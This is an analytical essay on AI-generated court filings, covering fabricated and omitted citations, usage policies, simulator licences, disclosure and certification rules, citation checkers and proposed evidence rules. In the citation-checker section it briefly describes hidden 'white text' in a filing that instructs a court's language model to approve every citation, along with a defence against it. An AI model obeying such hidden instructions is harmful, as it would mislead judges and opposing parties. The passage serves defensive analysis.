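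Laboratory studies of persuasion therefore don't prove that AI-written arguments sway courts, and the limited court data don't show that they do. In *The New Pro Se*, complaints with signs of AI drafting won no more often than other complaints by people without lawyers. A skilled lawyer with a strong model might do better than those litigants. To find out, researchers could ask retired judges to decide invented disputes from pairs of briefs written by people or by AI. They could also measure how often the judges notice a missing controlling decision by omitting one from some of the briefs.

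### Whether the other side will correct it

Defenders of the adversarial system can reply that it has a remedy for one-sided argument. The opponent has a strong incentive to find the missing case, and the judge can do her own research. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers exposed the fakes within two weeks. In *Couvrette*, the defendants' lawyers identified the first ones after about nine weeks. Correction could improve if AI also helps the opponent search for contrary authority.

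The protection depends on two chances to catch an error. If the opponent catches it with probability o, and the judge catches what the opponent misses with probability j, the chance that it survives is

s = (1 − o)(1 − j)

The next table uses invented rates to compare a fake case, which someone can look up, with a missing one.

| Error | Opponent | Opponent catches it | Judge catches what is left | Chance it survives |
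|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Has a lawyer | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Omitted authority | Has a lawyer | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Invented case | Absent or unable to check | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Omitted authority | Absent or unable to check | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In this example, an invented case is five times as likely to go undetected without the opponent's check, but an omission is only twice as likely, because the opponent was less likely to catch it anyway.

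Even an opponent with a lawyer may not catch fake citations. In *Lnu*, the government's brief did not mention the invented cases. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed citations that AI had made up, so neither was a reliable check on the other. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the judge removed all four lawyers and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years. *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (Robert, 2026) reports that judges have admonished lawyers for failing to spot and report an opponent's fake citations.

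An opponent without a lawyer is in a much weaker position. Suppose the landlord's lawyer files an AI-drafted brief that omits a decision allowing tenants to withhold rent when the heating fails. The tenant may not know that such a decision could exist. She could give the brief to a chatbot and ask what is missing. That might well help, but she would then have to explain the answer to a judge. The duty to disclose contrary authority is most valuable to someone like her, but it does not protect her if the landlord's lawyer left the research to a program and never learned of the decision.

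At some hearings, the judge hears only one party. For example, an employer might ask for an emergency order to stop a former employee from contacting its customers, and the judge might hear the request before the employee knows about it. North Dakota's version of the candour rule requires a lawyer at such a hearing to tell the judge all the facts she knows that would allow an informed decision, including those that hurt her client's case. This stricter duty takes the place of the missing opponent, but it too covers only what the lawyer knows. If she relies on a program's summary of the file, she could leave out a crucial email without realizing it.

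Default judgments raise a similar problem. The Los Angeles audit by Worledge and colleagues shows how errors can go uncorrected when the defendant never responds, but it did not examine whether AI had caused the defects it found.

Overloaded judges also have less time to check citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false AI citations. In the case before her, the only real decision cited in a lawyer's brief was one the other side had supplied. A magistrate judge in New York complained that five fake cases had forced him to research lawyers' misconduct instead of settling a routine question of procedure.

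Judges can make the same mistakes. Bloomberg Government reports that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticized two judges for publishing faulty rulings linked to AI hallucinations. A false statement of law in a published ruling is harder to remove than one in a brief, because a lawyer can repeat the error while accurately quoting a real decision.

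## What toolmakers, lawyers and courts can do about misuse

Judges and opponents see a misleading brief only after somebody has filed it. Toolmakers and lawyers can act earlier. A toolmaker can measure how often its program invents or omits material, but it usually doesn't know what happens to the output. A lawyer knows the case and decides what to file, even if she knows little about the program.

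### Usage policies

OpenAI has a rule similar to AgentCourt's warning. By October 3, 2025, its *Usage policies* barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users took this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering legal questions.

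Escher and colleagues' later audit confirmed that it did not stop. The law firm Baker Donelson advised clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. So if the employee who shouted "I resign" asks ChatGPT whether to take the $15,000, she may be breaking the policy, and she will probably get an answer anyway.

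Other companies have similar terms. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required businesses that offer legal guidance to consumers to have a qualified professional review the output first and to disclose the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents such terms as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted there, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer".

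That point is fair when a user ignores a clear warning, but less fair when the company that forbids her to ask for a recommendation gives her a confident one. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and could make it ask for missing facts or refer her to legal aid. If a company's terms forbid such requests but it trains its product to answer them, a court might reasonably give the rule little weight.

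### Designs that make misuse harder

Besides writing a policy, the maker of a training tool can print "simulated" on every page and put an invented court's name at the top. These labels would stop someone from filing a practice brief by accident, but anyone can still copy the text without them.

Invented law is a stronger protection. Many American college mock trials take place in a fictional state called Midlands, which has its own rules and precedents. A brief that relied on Midlands law would be useless in a real court, however well a program wrote it. But a lawyer preparing for a real appeal needs real law, so this design suits students better than practitioners.

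A toolmaker could also refuse real case files, which software can detect by recognizing a court's stamp or looking up a case number in public records. But the employee has no case number before she sues, and she can type in her story instead. The filter would also block her lawyer, who has a good reason to rehearse tomorrow's deposition.

Logs can help a court establish what happened, though they don't prevent misuse. A record of the instructions, the model version and the output could have shown whether the lawyer in *Fletcher* used AI only to tidy her paragraphs, as she told the court. But logs also put privacy at risk, because after *Heppner* a client who rehearses without her lawyer's direction has to assume that her opponent may be able to read the log.

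### What AgentCourt's statement can enforce

None of this helps much once the code is public. Chen and colleagues posted AgentCourt on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, with installation instructions. Their ethics statement is in the paper, which people can use the code without reading, and no known licence term requires those who download the code to follow the statement.

A licence is a copyright owner's permission for others to use a work. Without one, copyright law reserves most uses to the owner, apart from those that GitHub's terms allow. Miracle-2001's *BenCourt* (2024), a simulator of Chinese criminal trials, seems to have had no licence in 2024, because a software index listed a file of instructions for it but no licence. A standard open-source licence, by contrast, permits any use, including filing the output in court.

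Researchers could write a narrower licence. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that a large research collaboration released in 2022, forbids using the model to generate information for the administration of justice. Similar terms would turn AgentCourt's request into a legal condition. But only the copyright owner could enforce that condition, and a group of researchers in China is unlikely to sue an employee in Florida over a brief. Her employer, who has to pay a lawyer to answer the brief, has no rights under the licence.

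The statement still has some value because it tells honest readers what the system is for, and a company that built a product on the code could hardly claim that nobody had warned it. But it does almost nothing to prevent misuse by anyone else.

### What a firm can control

Law firms are in the best position to prevent misuse because they can control both the tool and the filing. Most start with a written policy on which tools lawyers may use and for what. But a policy alone achieves little. For example, the lawyer who left false descriptions of cases in his corrected filing chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

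The more useful step is to make lawyers tell each other when they use AI. A note on the draft could name the tool and list what nobody has checked yet, and the court would never need to see it. In *Withers*, such a note could have warned the city's local counsel while he could still act.

Records of review should be equally specific. "Reviewed by J.S." shows only that someone claims to have looked. A good record for the employee's brief might show that software compared the quotation from *Doe* with the opinion, that her lawyer read the whole opinion, and that nobody has yet compared the draft's account of the facts with the client's emails. Such a record is worth keeping because the lawyer can see from the last entry what to do next.

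Clients need to know about only some uses of AI. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires disclosure when the output will influence a significant decision in the case. A lawyer who uses software to find typing errors doesn't have to mention it. If she recommends rejecting the $15,000 offer partly because of a simulated verdict, her client should hear that before deciding.

### Disclosure and certification

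A court usually sees only the finished document, so it has to choose between asking how the filer produced it and asking whether it is accurate. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), by England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, collects several foreign rules. The table lists them with the council's own proposals and two American decisions.

| Court or body | Disclosure of AI use | What the filer must confirm | Status |
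|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Supreme Court | None, and lower courts may not require it | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since June 2026 |
| Fifth Circuit | Part of the proposed certificate | Someone reviewed any AI text for accuracy | Rejected in 2024 |
| Northern District of Texas | On the first page of a brief | Nothing extra | Local rule, 2024 |
| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | The tool, how the filer used it and the exact passages | Every citation to the law or the record is accurate | Judge's order, 2025 |
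| New South Wales Supreme Court | Affidavits must state that AI did not generate their content | Authorities in AI-assisted submissions exist, are accurate and are relevant | Practice note |
| Civil Justice Council | Declarations from witnesses and experts only | Lawyers' existing duties continue | Recommended in October 2026 |

Florida had a patchwork of local orders on AI before its highest court replaced them. *In re* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) added one line to the representations that every signer makes when filing a document, so there is no extra form. *Florida's New AI Rule* (Nicholson and Moreno, 2026) explains that anyone who signs and files a document now certifies the authorities it cites. A companion order stops local courts from adding their own AI disclosure or certification rules.

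A signer vouches for the grounds of the document only to the best of her "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new line about authorities has no such qualification. A signer who checked honestly and missed an error could therefore breach it. The court may then impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal, but must first give her notice and a chance to be heard.

New South Wales requires authorities to be relevant, which Florida's wording does not. But none of these rules would reveal that a decision had been left out, such as the 2019 ruling on written confirmations, because the filer confirms only what is in the document.

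The Fifth Circuit proposed its certificate in November 2023. The text, quoted in King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), would have covered people without lawyers too. More than a dozen lawyers and a federal judge objected, and Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reports their concern that the proposal could discourage useful AI. One email in the comments that the Fifth Circuit (2024) published has the subject line "5th Cir bans GenAI", although the proposal would have allowed AI text that somebody had reviewed. If the proposal was called a ban in a practising lawyer's email, an anxious litigant might well have read it that way.

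The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule on AI in 2024. In *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers that existing rules already required careful checking and that "I used AI" would be no excuse. It later fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* without needing a new rule. The Northern District of Texas, whose decisions the Fifth Circuit reviews, does require disclosure, so a lawyer in Dallas may have to disclose her use of AI in the trial court but not on appeal.

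### Why England treats witnesses differently

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council opposed a general requirement for lawyers to declare their use of AI. It reasoned that a named lawyer is already responsible for the document, that AI is becoming hard to separate from ordinary legal software, and that declarations would invite further questions and delay. It also worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the tool.

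The final report, published in October 2026, kept to this view. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the report makes 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction (detailed court rules) that would regulate AI according to risk. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI for the substance of their evidence if they gave enough detail for the other side to test that evidence.

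This distinction is sensible. A judge can test a lawyer's argument against the sources no matter who wrote it. A witness statement is valuable because it records what the witness remembers, in her own words, and a program that improves the wording may change the evidence. If the employee's statement says that she was "overwhelmed and unable to form a settled intention to resign", the judge needs to know whether she or a chatbot chose those words.

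The proposals do not yet cover people without lawyers. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that their use of AI was outside the working group's remit, but that the group wants guidance considered "as a matter of urgency". The group had explained in its interim report that a declaration might alert a judge to possible errors, but that people could ignore the requirement, and that the courts do not want to discourage the only help some of them have.

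### Whether disclosure finds the bad briefs

A disclosure rule helps a busy judge only if it points to the briefs that need checking. It may not, because careful people are more likely to follow it. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs, with these invented figures:

| How the filer worked | Briefs | Faulty briefs | Briefs that disclose AI | Faulty briefs that disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 400 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
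| With AI, carefully | 500 | 10 | 450 | 9 |
| With AI, carelessly | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 44 | 480 | 18 |

Of the briefs that disclose AI use, 3.8% are faulty, compared with 5% of the 520 that don't. A judge who checked only the briefs with disclosures would miss 26 of the 44 faulty ones.

The result depends on the assumption that careless filers disclose less often. If everyone who used AI disclosed it, the disclosed group would contain 40 of the 44. But the lawyers in *Lnu* and *Fletcher* denied or played down their use of AI even when judges asked them directly, so it seems unlikely that the people the rule most needs to reach would all comply.

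### Citation checkers

Courts can check filings for invented cases without asking filers whether they used AI. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, has offered a free citation lookup since 2024, and a court could connect similar software to its electronic filing system.

The software would produce many false alarms, because databases are incomplete and people mistype real citations. Suppose the 1,000 briefs contain 30,000 citations, of which 100 are invented. A checker that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 invented citations and 299 real ones. About three in four flags would be wrong, so a flag is a reason to ask the filer about the citation but far from sufficient for a sanction.

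The best time to question a citation is before the document reaches the judge. When a tenant submits her answer to an eviction claim, the court's filing system could show her which case it cannot find and let her check it again. This would take little effort from the court and would help her more than a warning about penalties. It would also give the court better evidence against someone who saw the message and filed the fake citation anyway.

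A checker can confirm that *Doe* exists, but using a language model to judge whether *Doe* supports the argument would bring new risks. The Civil Justice Council's interim report describes "white text", words that people can't see on the page but software can read. A dishonest filer could use it to instruct the model to approve every citation. The court could reduce this risk by converting the document to an image and extracting only the visible words.

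### A simulated verdict as evidence

A brief is argument, not evidence, so the rules of evidence do not apply to it. They would apply if the employee offered the jury evidence that she had won 15 of her 20 mock trials.

In federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert witnesses. Their testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule does not clearly cover a program's conclusions if a party offers them without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap. The first version, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, extended Rule 702's standards to all "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments.

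The advisory committee published that version in August 2025 and rewrote it after mixed comments. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, which covers only artificial intelligence. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give the opponent reasonable notice.

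A court would almost certainly exclude the employee's 15 simulated wins under this draft. Courts generally don't let a human expert tell a jury which side should win, and a program's verdict is no more helpful. The simulation also lacked her evening email, so it did not rest on sufficient facts. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges deciding whether the methods are reliable should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators have tested it. Suttle and Lillis's experiment raises doubts about reliability, because some simulated judges often changed the winner when only the order of the arguments changed.

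A simulated verdict could be more relevant in a malpractice suit. Suppose the employee's lawyer carelessly tells her to reject the $15,000 offer, she loses, and she sues him. They would then dispute what her claim was worth when the offer was open. An expert on employment cases might use simulations as part of an estimate, and Rule 702 would already let the judge examine how the expert used them. If the employee offered only a printout of the simulation, without an expert, the judge could still exclude it as irrelevant or misleading, but would have no rule written specifically for such evidence.

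The committee held back the revised draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then planned an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

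Part of the hesitation comes from disagreement about how often the problem arises. In testimony that the U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing, a witness reported finding no case in which anyone offered a generative AI program's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases, but they may have meant other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. Waiting seems reasonable for court simulations.

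The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. It would require someone who calls evidence an AI fake to first produce some evidence of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to prove that the challenged evidence was probably genuine. Under that rule, the employee could not force her employer to authenticate the evening email to this higher standard just by claiming that a machine wrote it.

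### New rules or existing duties

Opponents of AI-specific rules have a strong argument where lawyers are concerned. eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024) cites an article by Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown, who argue that current rules already hold people accountable for their filings, whether or not they use AI. Every lawyer in the sanctions cases had broken some existing duty, so a new certificate would have required them to do what they were already failing to do.

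Supporters can answer that the existing duties have not worked well. The number of recorded cases involving US lawyers rose steeply in the two years after *Mata*. A specific promise at the moment of signing might make a tired lawyer stop and check when a general duty she learned years ago would not. The promise adds almost no work, because most of the work is opening the sources, which she has to do anyway.

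No one has shown that the promise works. Researchers could test it in Florida, where some local courts had AI orders before June 2026 and others did not. They could run a citation checker over old filings from both groups and compare the share of invented cases before and after the orders began. Counting sanctions would be a poor substitute, because a judge who has just issued an AI order probably looks harder for violations.

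Disclosure rules burden filers more than certificates of accuracy do. Judge Arteaga's order requires filers to identify precisely which portions AI generated. A person who has revised a draft with a chatbot 20 times can't honestly do that. She may fear that the judge will distrust the whole brief if she tries, and may give up a useful tool or use it without disclosing it.

The burden also falls unevenly. Florida's rule imposes the same duty on a lawyer, who often has Westlaw, a paralegal and insurance, as on the tenant, who has a phone and the public library. If a judge strikes the tenant's only answer because it cites a fake case, the tenant may lose her home by default. Before striking it, the judge should normally let her file a corrected answer. The rule's requirement of notice and a hearing allows this but does not guarantee it.

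On balance, Florida's approach is better than disclosure because it regulates the accuracy of the document and leaves people free to choose their tools. It would be fairer if the state also gave them an easy way to check that accuracy.

### A brief from a simulator

Suppose the employee lives in Florida and has no lawyer. She finds a court simulator on GitHub that a hobbyist adapted from a research project to use American law. She runs it through her account with an AI company and types in her story without mentioning the evening email. Her simulated lawyer wins. She turns down the $15,000, sues in state court and later files the lawyer's closing speech as her brief. The brief cites a nonexistent case and states that she did nothing after the quarrel to confirm that she was leaving.

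| Party | What it could know | What it could have done | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | That she sent the email, and that nobody can find the case | Looked up the case and removed the false sentence | Both errors, to the court |
| Researchers | How often their simulated lawyers invent or omit things | Used fictional law or marked the output | Probably nothing |
| Hobbyist | That the new version used real American law | Added a citation check | Probably nothing |
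| AI company | What she typed, if it reviews conversations | Made the model ask for missing facts | Unsettled |
| Employer's lawyer | That the case is fake and the email exists | Told the court | His duties to his client and the court |
| Judge | What both sides filed | Questioned her and allowed a correction | The ruling, which she can appeal |

The court can easily find someone responsible for the brief. The employee signed it, so she vouched for its authorities. She also knew about the email, so she cannot say that the sentence about her conduct was true to the best of her knowledge. The judge can strike the brief or make her pay some of her employer's costs, if she can afford to.

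Responsibility for the decision to sue is much harder to place. She lost a $15,000 settlement because she trusted a program that would have argued either side. The researchers can point to their warning, and the hobbyist gave the software away. US product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses, so neither is likely to owe her anything. The AI company can point to a usage policy that she broke. Nippon's lawsuit may show whether an AI company in this position practises law without a licence, but that suit concerns an opponent's legal bills and won't settle what the company owes its own user.

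The employee could have complained to the bar and sued for malpractice if a lawyer had given her the same advice. A friend who gave it might have broken Florida's licensing law. If she had run a downloaded model on her own laptop, even the AI company would have had no part in the exchange, and only she would have known that the mock trial took place.

A business that hosted the simulator and charged for it would be easier to hold responsible. It would have a contract with her, logs of the session and money to pay a judgment, and under a law like New York's proposed S7263 it could be liable if the program went on to advise her. The business would therefore have a reason to ask about the email, but the hobbyist would still be offering his version for free, with no such reason to ask.
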